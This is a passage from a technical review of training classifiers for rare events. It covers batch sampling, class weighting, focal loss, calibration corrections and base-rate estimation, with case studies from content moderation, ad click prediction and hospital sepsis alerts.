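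The two schemes also steer training differently. Each batch gives a gradient, the direction in which the program adjusts the network's parameters. If $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the average gradients on positives and negatives, a batch with an expected share $q$ of positives has an expected gradient of

$$q\,g_1 + (1-q)\,g_0.$$

In the shuffled stream, $q$ is 0.001, so the gradient is unbiased for the natural loss. Training on half-positive batches minimises a reweighted loss, so the gradient is unbiased for that loss but biased for the natural one.

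Shuffled batches are noisier in relative terms. The number of positives per batch averages 0.256, with a standard deviation of about 0.51, twice the average. Most batches contain no positives, and a batch with just one gives positives four times their average weight. Momentum, which is commonly used to blend each gradient with recent ones, smooths out much of this noise. At the usual setting of 0.9, it averages over roughly ten batches, and only 8% of sequences of ten batches contain no positives.

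Batches without positives also do less damage than one might expect. With log loss, a negative with score $s$ pushes the log-odds down in proportion to $s$, while a positive pushes them up in proportion to $1-s$. Once the scores average 0.001, a batch of 256 negatives pushes down by a total of about 0.26, and the next positive pushes up by almost 1. Since a positive arrives in about one batch in four, the pushes cancel. This argument covers only the general level of the scores, and the network might still get worse at recognizing positives during the batches without them.

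Repeating the same positives carries a different risk. A large network can memorize 100 positives, after which their loss is close to zero and they have almost no further effect on training. The negatives continue to lower scores everywhere else, including in regions of the input space where new positives will appear. The network then scores its training positives almost perfectly and new positives much lower, as some flexible clinical models probably did after oversampling.

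### Batch normalisation and live data

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each internal value and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, both come from the current batch. The program also keeps running averages of them, which the finished network uses for every case.

The stored mean and standard deviation depend on the training mix. Suppose one internal value behaves like the feature in the two-Gaussian example, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 among negatives and 3 among positives. Its overall mean and standard deviation are 0.003 and 1.004 at the natural rate, but 1.5 and 1.8 in half-positive batches. When a network trained on half-positive batches is used on cases that are almost all negative, the normalised value averages −0.83 instead of 0 and varies about half as much as in training.

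That mismatch is harmless as long as the stored figures don't change. The network normalises each case as it did in training, when many negatives had values near −0.83. The mismatch causes problems if an engineer updates the figures on live data, which is a common way to adapt a network to a new camera or scanner, or runs the network in training mode by mistake. A typical negative then has a normalised value of 0, which in training was halfway between the classes.

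For the balanced detector with a threshold of 0.5, the FPR would rise from 6.7% to about 50%. With a threshold set earlier on known negatives, it would rise from 1% to about 32%. AUROC would not reveal either increase, because the order of the cases along this one value stays the same. A real network has thousands of such values, each shifted by a different amount, so its ranking of the cases could change too.

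With a shuffled stream, refreshing the figures would change almost nothing, because the training mix already matches the live mix. These calculations use an idealised example and show only that a developer who trains on rich batches and then refreshes the figures needs to set the threshold again.

### Changing the sampler and the batch size

*Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026) compares four ways of drawing batches from the same dataset, CIFAR-100-LT, which has small photographs in 100 classes. In its most imbalanced version, the largest class has 500 training images and the smallest has five. About 94% of shuffled batches of 128 images have none from the smallest class.

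Uniform sampling is the ordinary shuffled stream, and class-balanced sampling gives every class the same chance. Square-root sampling picks each class in proportion to the square root of its size. Progressive sampling moves steadily from the natural mix to the balanced one over 200 passes. Within each of three runs, all four samplers used the same images and the same starting parameters. At a ratio of 100, the average accuracies on a test set with equal numbers of every class were:

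| Training images in the class | Uniform | Class-balanced | Square-root | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 10.8% | 9.2% | 10.9% | 13.5% |
| 21 to 100 | 38.4% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 38.6% |
| Over 100 | 66.7% | 57.7% | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| All classes | 39.7% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 40.0% |

Class-balanced sampling did worse everywhere, even on the rare classes it is meant to help. At a ratio of 50, it still did worse overall (39.9% versus 44.1%), but results on the rare classes were about equal.

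The test set was balanced, so training on the natural mix offset the network's scores against the rare classes, by 4.6 in log-odds between the largest class and the smallest. Yuan did not correct for this. Class-balanced training should have had no such offset but still gave lower accuracy, which suggests that it harmed what the network learned by more than the accuracies show.

The same reasoning weakens the case for progressive sampling. Its advantage on rare classes was 2.1 to 3.2 percentage points in every run. But training ended on nearly balanced batches, which raises the scores of rare classes, and a uniform network with corrected scores might have done as well. The learning rate also dropped sharply at pass 160, when the mix was already 80% of the way to balanced, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

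Yuan attributes the failure of class-balanced sampling to overfitting and noisier gradients. Yuan calculates that balancing multiplies the variance of a five-image class's contribution to the gradient by about 470. That figure seems too high, because if images are drawn independently, as Yuan assumes, the variance rises in proportion to the class's share of the batch, not to the square of that share. This gives a factor of about 22. The class's contribution also rises 22-fold, so its noise falls relative to its size.

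Overfitting is the more convincing explanation. Under class-balanced sampling, each of the five images appeared about 22 times per pass and over 4,000 times in the whole run, varied only by random cropping and flipping.

Yuan's class-balanced sampler chose the class of each image independently, so a given class was still missing from about 28% of batches. The sampler changed the average share of each class much more than it reduced the variation in class mix between batches, so the experiment does not show that steady batches are harmful either.

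Batch size, by contrast, leaves the average share of rare cases alone but changes how often a batch has none. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on image sets with various degrees of imbalance and varied the batch size. The size hardly mattered on balanced data, but on heavily imbalanced data small batches gave the best accuracy, even though many of them had no image from the rare classes.

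The researchers suggest that small batches reduce overfitting. They also found that standard training eventually fits all the training data, including the rare cases, but takes longer when the imbalance is greater. Batches without positives therefore seem to slow the learning of rare cases but not prevent it. However, smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data and noisier gradients for every class, so their advantage may have little to do with rare cases.

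Their comparison of training methods agrees with Yuan's result on a much larger network, with modern augmentation (random changes to the training images) for every method. At a ratio of 100, again on balanced test sets, the accuracies were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.9% | 47.7% | 78.6% |
| Resampling to balance | 82.1% | 42.8% | 72.1% |
| Class weights | 81.8% | 42.1% | 71.4% |

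Accuracy on the rare classes of CIFAR-100 was 20.1% with plain training, 18.4% with resampling and 17.1% with class weights. The three methods ranked in the same order on three more practical datasets (skin lesions, eye disease and satellite images), but the differences were all under one percentage point.

The researchers also measured how tightly the features of rare training images clustered around their class average, since tight clustering is a sign of overfitting. A classifier that simply picked the class with the nearest average agreed with the network on 97% of cases after resampling and 92% after standard training. The paper's text describes the clustering as worse in standard training, but the published figures indicate that it was worse after resampling, which fits the idea that balancing encourages the network to memorise rare cases.

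Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the class mix of both the training and test sets. Test error was lowest when the training mix was nearly the same as the test mix, and the best training mix moved closer to the test mix with more data. They conclude that training on data more balanced than the data in use may be misguided.

The logit offset alone could produce this result, so it is not strong support for using natural batches to train a rare-event detector. A network that picks the most probable class makes the fewest errors when its scores have no offset, which happens when the two mixes match. This would be true even if every mix gave the same ranking.

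The offset may also explain why, with 200 images in each rare class, adding images of the common classes first raised accuracy on a balanced test set and then lowered it. In logistic regression, extra negatives only add information, as long as one corrects the intercept. Correcting the networks' scores and measuring accuracy again would have been an easy way to test whether the same holds for them.

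Yuan reports neither a calibration measure nor the false positive rate, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues discuss only accuracy and test error. Their test sets were mostly balanced and had many classes, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms at a base rate of 0.001.

Stratified batches that keep rare events at their natural rate would provide the cleanest test of keeping the mix steady from batch to batch, but *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* proposes them for predicting quantities, where there are no alarms to count. These batches also have to be large, and large batches did worst under heavy imbalance.

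### When class weights wear off

A weight of 999 on each positive should add 6.9 to every log-odds score, according to the reweighted-loss result. This result assumes that the network reaches the best possible trade-off between errors on positives and errors on negatives. A network that fits every training case perfectly makes no errors on those cases, so it faces no such trade-off in training.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weighting on photographs of cats and dogs, with 5,000 training images of each. They trained the same network with weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, most of the weighted networks called about the same share dogs as unweighted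 ones did.

The networks also came to agree on individual images. For each weighting, the researchers took a majority vote over nine runs, and on average 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label to a test image. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, agreement was 78%. The first figure is slightly inflated because majority votes vary less than single runs, but the comparison still makes a large effect of the weights unlikely.

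Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect. Flipping labels makes the two classes overlap, so the ideal scores depend on the weights. But the network could still fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and this was enough to make the weights irrelevant.

A small example shows how weights lose their effect. Suppose the nearest negative lies at $x=0$ and the nearest positive at $x=1$, and the detector's log-odds are $k(x-c)$, where $c$ is the boundary between the classes and $k$ is its steepness. When both cases are well on the correct side, log loss falls almost exponentially with the score. With a weight of $w$ on the positive, the total loss is approximately

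$$e^{-kc} + w\,e^{-k(1-c)},$$

which is lowest at

$$c = \frac12 - \frac{\ln w}{2k}.$$

Without weights, the boundary is halfway between the two cases, at 0.5. With a weight of 999, it moves to 0.33 when $k$ is 20, but only to 0.465 when $k$ is 100 and 0.497 when $k$ is 1,000. Because the classes are separable, a larger $k$ always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing $k$ and the boundary moves back toward the middle.

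Substituting $c$ into the log-odds in this example gives $k(x-\frac12) + \frac12\ln w$. The weight therefore adds an offset of only 3.45, half of what the formula predicts, and this offset becomes negligible once the first term reaches the hundreds. A developer who subtracted the full 6.9 would overcorrect, and the detector would understate the odds by a factor of about 32 relative to unweighted training.

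Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the general theory. For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes whatever the weights, which affect only the speed. The approach is very slow. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. When the data are not separable, the weights keep their effect and shift the boundary in the overlapping region, much as in ordinary theory. The paper's experiments used small artificial datasets and did not measure calibration.

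How much of the offset remains therefore depends largely on when training stops. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights on a BERT language model took over 100 passes to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A detector fine-tuned in the usual way will probably still show a good part of the offset.

The weights' effect also depends on the network's settings. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, because it stops $k$ from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. Batch normalisation preserved some of the effect in one type of network, and removing it made the effect vanish, but the researchers could not say why. They point out that it is odd for the effective weight of a rare class to depend on the size of a regularisation penalty.

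Discarding data affects a network differently from weighting it. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the networks leaned towards the other class, and weights meant to cancel the imbalance did not correct this. Vo (2025) found the same at imbalances of up to 16:1 in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a small replication with three runs per setting. In that replication, even L2 regularisation did not help the weights correct the imbalance.

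Discarding negatives can move the widest-margin boundary because it can remove the negatives nearest to the positives. Repeating or weighting positives leaves every case in place, so it does not move this boundary. Fixed-fraction batches repeat positives, so in the long run they should lose their effect on the boundary, just as weights do.

The dispute over these findings concerns the loss rather than the network. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights fade because log loss has an exponential tail, meaning that it falls exponentially as a correct score grows. They propose a loss with a polynomial tail, such as one over the score. In the example above, the total loss is then $\frac{1}{kc} + \frac{w}{k(1-c)}$. The steepness $k$ now scales both terms equally, so it has no influence on the best boundary,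 which is at

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{w}}.$$

With a weight of 999 the boundary stays at 0.03, however long training continues.

In one idealised setting with a balanced test set, the error of a classifier trained with the weighted polynomial loss provably approaches zero as the data grow, while the widest-margin boundary gets at least one case in eight wrong under severe imbalance. The proof for the polynomial loss required a weight equal to the cube of the imbalance ratio, much larger than the usual weight. In tests on cats and dogs at a 10:1 imbalance and on photographs of faces, the weighted polynomial loss beat weighted log loss by up to 9 percentage points of accuracy. Stopping training early helped both losses. Discarding cases from the larger class and training with ordinary log loss was a strong alternative.

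The reply seems right about the mechanism, but it does not help much with calibration. With a polynomial tail, the score is no longer a log-odds. For the loss used in the experiments, the odds of a positive grow roughly as the square of a large score, so weighting rescales large scores instead of adding a constant to them. Analytic correction would not work, and the developer would need learned recalibration to get probabilities. The researchers measured accuracy, not calibration or FPR. So did Byrd and Lipton and Vo, who also tracked the share of images assigned to each class.

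These results seem to conflict with those from the chest X-ray networks of Caplin and colleagues, whose scores moved by almost exactly the logit offset at a weight of 99:1. The most likely explanation is that the X-ray networks did not fit every training image. Pneumonia is hard to see and its labels are unreliable, so a network that stops training before it memorises the images still makes errors on them, and weighting can trade one type of error for the other. The cat-and-dog networks trained on 10,000 images for 1,000 passes and had no training errors left to trade.

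A developer cannot know in advance where a new detector will fall between these cases. It depends on the number of passes, the regularisation, the size of the network and how far the classes overlap, none of which appears in the offset formula. The developer therefore has to measure the offset through learned recalibration on data not used in training. The training set won't work for this, because memorised positives score near 1 whatever the true offset is.

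The correction can also be checked roughly without labels, because a calibrated detector's average score equals the base rate. If subtracting 6.9 leaves an average live score of 0.00003 in a stream where one case in 1,000 is positive, the correction went too far.

### Alternatives that keep natural batches

The simplest way to avoid these problems without changing the batches is to change the network's initial scores. An untrained network usually gives every case a score near 0.5. At a base rate of 0.001, the negatives in the first batches push the scores down about 999 times as hard as the positives push them up, so early training does little except lower all the scores.

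Lin and colleagues avoided this in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) by setting the bias of the final layer, the constant in its log-odds, so that every score started at 0.01. In the running example, the natural choice is a bias of −6.9, which gives a starting score of 0.001. The upward and downward pushes then cancel from the first step, and the network uses what remains to learn which features distinguish the classes. The change adds no computation and, with log loss, does not shift the final scores if the network trains for long enough.

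*Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (Menon et al., 2021) proposes logit adjustment, which corrects the scores for the class frequencies. One version applies the correction after training. The other adds the log of each class's frequency to its score during training and leaves it out in use. For a detector with two classes, the first version is the analytic correction in reverse, since it turns scores for the natural class mix into scores for a balanced one. It has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

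The second version adds a constant to every log-odds score during training. If the final layer has a free bias, training follows the same path as it would with the bias started at that low constant, unless a regularisation penalty acts on the bias. Le Folgoc and colleagues' loss for biased medical datasets is related, but uses the model's own estimate of the base rate instead of a fixed constant.

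Wang, Chatterji and colleagues warn that additive corrections fail, as weights do, when a network is trained to a perfect fit without regularisation. But in their comparison on cats and dogs, a carefully tuned version of the logit-adjusted loss was about as accurate as their polynomial loss.

Focal loss, the main proposal of Lin and colleagues, reduces the influence of easy cases. It multiplies the log loss by $(1-s)^\gamma$ for positives and $s^\gamma$ for negatives, where $s$ is the score and $\gamma$ is usually 2. With $\gamma = 2$, a negative with a score of 0.01 keeps one ten-thousandth of its ordinary loss, while a positive with the same score keeps 98%. Lin and colleagues designed it for object detectors, which examine a huge number of positions in every image, most of them containing no object.

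Focal loss is not a proper loss, so its scores are not probabilities. Minimising the expected loss for $\gamma=2$ shows how a perfect detector would score cases of different risks:

| True risk | Score with focal loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |

A detector trained with focal loss ranks cases correctly, and at a threshold of 0.5 it raises the same alarms as one trained with log loss. But when events are rare, most of its scores are far too high. Subtracting a constant would not correct them, because the log-odds are too small in magnitude by a factor of about 2.7 at every level of risk. Temperature scaling would correct them almost completely, although it cannot remove a logit offset. An analyst who assumes that focal loss works like a class weight would therefore apply the wrong correction.

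Evidence is mixed on whether focal loss improves what a network learns. In the benchmark by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, focal loss scored lower than plain training on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100 (83.2% against 84.9%) and on CINIC-10 (74.9% against 78.6%), and about the same on most of the other datasets. The benchmark again measured accuracy, so it does not show whether focal loss lowers the FPR.

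Two-stage training first trains the whole network on batches with the natural class mix, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on class-balanced batches. Kang and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* and judged it by accuracy on large sets of photographs. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that features learned from imbalanced data worked better with a final layer fitted to balanced samples. The approach assumes that most of the harm from imbalance is in the final layer.

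This arrangement is practical for a rare-event detector because the final layer is a logistic regression on the network's features, so the theory of resampled logistic regression applies to it, including the constant offset. The theory's limits also apply. The network in Yuan's experiments passes 64 features to its final layer. Fitting 64 slopes to 100 positives and 100 negatives would give a very noisy ranking, and keeping 25 or more negatives per positive would be safer.

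The features may also separate the training positives from the negatives perfectly, since the network learned those features from the same cases. The regression then has no finite solution. Fitting the final layer on held-out cases, or with a penalty on large slopes, avoids this. An activation probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, has the same structure and the same problem when positives are few.

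Two-stage methods may help less when the rest of the training is already good. In a comparison by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, the two-stage method MiSLAS scored 85.1% on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. Plain training with the same improvements scored 84.9% and 47.7%.

Finally, a program can store positives and reuse them. Some losses penalise the network for ranking positives below negatives, so they need at least one positive in every batch. Shuffling leaves 77% of batches without one, and *Ranking Regularization for Critical Rare Classes* solves this with a buffer of the lowest-scoring positives. Its stated goal, unusual in this literature, is to reduce false positives at a high TPR, which is much closer to what the operator of a detector needs than accuracy on a balanced test set.

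The buffer brings back some of the risks of rich batches. It repeats the same few positives, the hardest ones, which in practice often include mislabelled cases. If a negative labelled as positive enters the buffer, it will keep a low score and stay there, and much of the network's training will go toward raising the scores of ordinary cases that resemble it. Because the sampling depends on more than the label, converting the scores to probabilities requires learned recalibration.

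## Records of deployed systems: moderation, advertising and hospital alerts

The experiments on fraud, disease and images all began with labelled data, so the researchers could set the positive fraction by discarding, repeating or weighting cases. The developer of a content-moderation classifier, which flags hateful, sexual or violent text, starts with unlabelled traffic and has to find the positives first. How the developer finds them determines whether a formula can still remove the logit offset.

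### Finding positives in live traffic

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Of the user prompts they sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats. Labelling 10,000 random prompts would therefore yield about four examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats.

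The team turned to active learning, in which the current model helps choose the next cases to label. The model scored a large random sample of prompts, and the team selected some at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

To test this, they trained one series of models with active learning and another with random sampling. Both started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round the latest model scored 500,000 prompts, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them.

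| Category | Share of random prompts | Share of actively chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |

On about 5,500 production prompts, active learning also improved PR-AUC more in every category. If those prompts were a random sample, only two to five of them would involve self-harm, too few to measure PR-AUC reliably in that category. Active learning changed the negatives in the training data too, because prompts with scores near 0.5 include many harmless ones that look suspicious. The experiment is good evidence that active learning makes better use of a labelling budget, but it doesn't show that a higher positive fraction helps in itself.

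### Why the offset is no longer constant

Sampling by label alone adds the same offset to every log-odds score. Selection by score depends on the text rather than the label, so the correct offset is zero, as it is for the payments that fraud investigators check. Selection raised the share of positives from 3.4% to 40%, so the label-only formula would wrongly subtract 2.9 from every score.

OpenAI's full training set was even harder to correct because it also included public datasets and synthetic examples, some written by GPT-3 to supply rare categories such as self-harm. Each source has its own positive fraction and style of text. For instance, the phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the model could flag the phrase without any other text. If 10% of live texts with that phrase were hateful, the offset for those texts would be 3.6, while other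 texts might have none. Early versions also gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#", probably because many of the hateful examples were short tweets.

Subtracting a constant large enough to correct the scores of these texts would make all the other scores too low. Markov and colleagues instead added 69,000 synthetic examples, including sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a blanket. Average PR-AUC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. PR-AUC on a fixed test set depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so the new examples changed what the model had learned.

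Keyword search can distort the training data even more. Suppose 60 of the 100 positives in the running example contain a certain slur, and so do 540 harmless posts that quote or discuss it. The developer searches for the slur, keeps the 60 positives and adds 60 negatives drawn at random from all traffic. On average, fewer than one of those negatives contains the slur. More than 99% of posts with the slur are therefore positive in training, compared with only 10% in use. Keeping the 540 harmless posts as negatives would fix that, but the training data would still lack the 40 positives without the slur.

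Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether active learning can recover from such a start. Their positives were social media comments with hate speech against religious groups, 1.34% of the training data. The first labelled set had 50 hateful comments, all targeting Muslims, and 50 random negatives. Each strategy then chose 1,000 more comments to label. These are averages over 25 runs:

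| Strategy | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other religions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Scores closest to 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Least like the labelled set | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |

A model trained only on anti-Muslim hate gives very low scores to hate against other religions, so those comments rarely score near 0.5 and nobody labels them. The strategy in the last row trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments that this classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it found, 94 targeted religions other than Islam.

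A shift in all the scores could explain part of the difference in recall. Silcock and Löwe weighted the classes equally in training, which should inflate the scores, and precision was below 0.2 for every strategy. But such a shift does not readily explain why one model found both kinds of hate about equally often while another found anti-Muslim hate five times as often as the rest. The problem does not always arise. In a similar test on news articles, every strategy except random sampling found 86% to 91% of the articles on a topic missing from the first set.

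Silcock and Löwe also point out that statistical corrections for this kind of bias require every document to have had a known, nonzero chance of being labelled. Keyword search doesn't meet this requirement, but a pipeline like OpenAI's, which takes some prompts at random, can meet it if the developer records the probabilities.

### Curated data and real conversations

Public examples may differ a lot from live traffic. When Markov and colleagues trained a model on about 90,000 public examples, its PR-AUC for self-harm on production prompts was only 0.063. Adding synthetic examples raised it to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production prompts raised it to 0.621.

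Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, studied this gap using 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. They found 7.1% of the prompts toxic. They trained the same language model on different datasets and tested each version on half of the ToxicChat prompts:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 toxic prompts tested |
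|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 22 |
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 115 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% | 32 |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 14 |

The version trained on ToxicChat caught slightly more toxic prompts than the version trained on RealToxicPrompts, with about a fifth as many false alarms. Changing the threshold could not close that gap, because raising it for the RealToxicPrompts version to reduce false alarms would also lower recall. The two versions therefore ranked the prompts differently. The datasets differ in subject, style and labelling rules as well as in the fraction of positive examples, so the comparison cannot show how much that fraction contributed to the gap.

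Existing tools mostly missed the toxic prompts. OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of only 11.7%, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, had a recall of 2.7% at its recommended threshold. HateBERT, an open model, had a recall of 77.3% but a precision of only 6.3%. That precision is below the base rate, so a prompt it flagged was less likely to be toxic than one picked at random.

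The base rate behind these precisions is uncertain. To save work, Lin, Wang and colleagues treated prompts with very low Perspective scores as harmless without reading them, and they say they tested the detectors only on prompts that people had labelled. About 13% of those labelled prompts were toxic. At that rate, a detector with HateBERT's recall would have a precision of at least 10% even if it flagged every harmless prompt. The reported 6.3% must therefore come from a set with a lower base rate, perhaps the whole test half.

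### Estimating the base rate

A developer needs the base rate to predict precision, and to correct the scores if the sampling rates are unknown. The simplest way to estimate it is to label a random sample. Four positives among 10,000 prompts give an estimate of 0.04%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.10%. OpenAI's two figures for self-harm, 0.04% and 0.09%, may differ only by chance, since the second is probably based on about five positive prompts. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate takes about 100 positives, or 250,000 labels at a rate of 0.04%.

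A stratified sample uses labels more efficiently. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of a million posts. The developer labels 1,000 flagged posts and finds 200 positives, then labels 4,000 unflagged posts and finds two. Each labeled post represents 10 posts in the first group and about 248 in the second, so weighting the positives gives an estimated total of 2,000 + 495, or about 0.25% of posts. Without the weights, the estimate would be 202 out of 5,000, or about 4%.

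The standard error is about 15% of the estimate, compared with 28% for a random sample of the same size. Most of the 15% comes from the two positives among unflagged posts. Skipping the unflagged posts would make the estimate look more precise but would leave out every positive that the detector misses. ToxicChat's filter could leave out positives in the same way, although in a trial it missed only one of 48 toxic prompts.

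The expectation-maximisation method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 needs no new labels. It starts with the positive fraction in training, $\pi_0$, as its first guess at the base rate, and repeats two steps. The first corrects each score $s_i$ for the current guess $\pi$:

$$\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \frac{s_i}{1-s_i}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

The second takes the average of the corrected probabilities $p_i$ as the next guess.

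Suppose a detector trained on balanced data gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and is calibrated on that mix. Then 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives in training score 0.9. Of 1,000 live posts, 140 score 0.9 and 860 score 0.1.

| Round | Corrected 0.9 | Corrected 0.1 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 21.2% |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.029 | 12.4% |
| 3 | 0.560 | 0.015 | 9.2% |
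| 4 | 0.476 | 0.011 | 7.6% |
| Final | 0.321 | 0.006 | 5.0% |

The final estimate is 50 positives, 45 of them with high scores. This matches the counts, because 90% of 50 positives and 10% of 950 negatives add up to 140 high scores.

The method assumes that only the base rate has changed since training. If 12% of live negatives score 0.9 instead of 10%, the same 140 high scores imply a base rate of only 2.6%, but the method still gives 5.0%. Even small errors matter when events are very rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, this detector would give a high score to 10.08% of posts, compared with 10% if there were no positives. In a sample of 100,000 posts, chance moves that share by about 0.1 percentage points, which is more than the 0.08-point difference. A detector with a much lower FPR would do better. However, a developer who found the training positives by score or keyword also lacks a single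 $\pi_0$ to start from.

### Advertising: discarding negatives and correcting for it

Advertising systems predict whether a person will click on an ad. Clicks are rare, but each ad gets a label soon after it is shown, without any human work. The developer can therefore keep all the clicks and discard non-clicks at a known rate.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system that combines decision trees with logistic regression and serves more than 750 million daily users. The Facebook team discards some of the negatives for training, then corrects the predicted probabilities with the same formula that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use for fraud detection.

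Google's system corrects for sampling during training instead. It keeps every search that led to an ad click, plus a fraction $r$ of the other searches (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013, *Ad Click Prediction*). Each ad from a search without clicks gets a weight of $1/r$ in the loss. This weight cancels the chance of selection, so the expected loss is the same as on the full data.

The weights matter because searches are sampled whole, so an ad's chance of selection depends on more than its own label. An unclicked ad always stays in the data if someone clicked another ad in the same search. Suppose $r$ is 1%. An unclicked ad that appears alone has a 1% chance of selection, which gives an offset of 4.6. If another ad appears beside it and has a 10% chance of being clicked, the unclicked ad's chance of selection rises to 10.9% and the offset falls to 2.2. The weights correct for both cases,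 which subtracting a single constant can't do.

Such errors can affect which ad people see, because Google's auction uses click probabilities as well as bids. Suppose an auction ranks ads by bid times probability. A bid of $1 with a 2% chance of a click is worth 2 cents, and a bid of $3 with a 0.5% chance is worth 1.5 cents, so the first ad should win. An uncorrected offset of 4.6 raises the probabilities to 67% and 33%, and the second ad wins instead.

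McMahan and colleagues report that even fairly aggressive discarding had a very mild effect on accuracy, and that the exact value of $r$ mattered little. Weighting did not fully calibrate the predictions, because wrong modelling assumptions and missing features also cause errors. Google therefore adds learned recalibration. A flexible increasing function reduced the bias at both high and low probabilities more than a two-parameter curve did. The team warns that calibration still has no theoretical guarantee, since the predictions influence which ads appear and therefore which data the system learns from next.

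### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the medical records software company Epic Systems released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

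Epic's own results for its sepsis prediction tool were better. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had identified cases from billing codes. Changing the definition can change the base rate and the number of alarms that count as false, even if the model stays the same.

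In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted decision trees and which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had all adapted it. They set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

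| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold (0–100) | AUROC | FPR | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 4.0 |

MetroHealth had the lowest FPR but not the highest precision, because sepsis was rarest there. At Oregon's sepsis rate, MetroHealth's TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 50%. The difference in sepsis rate also accounts for about half of the precision gap between Michigan and Oregon, but it cannot explain why thresholds differed between hospitals. Michigan and Emory had similar sepsis rates, yet a threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory.

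The old version had a precision of only 7% to 14% on the same patients at the same sensitivity, so the new one roughly halved the number of false alarms per true alarm. Because the patients were the same, the base rate cannot explain the improvement, but Epic had made several changes, including a revised algorithm and local adaptation. None of these studies varied the share of sepsis cases in training, so they do not isolate the effect of sampling.

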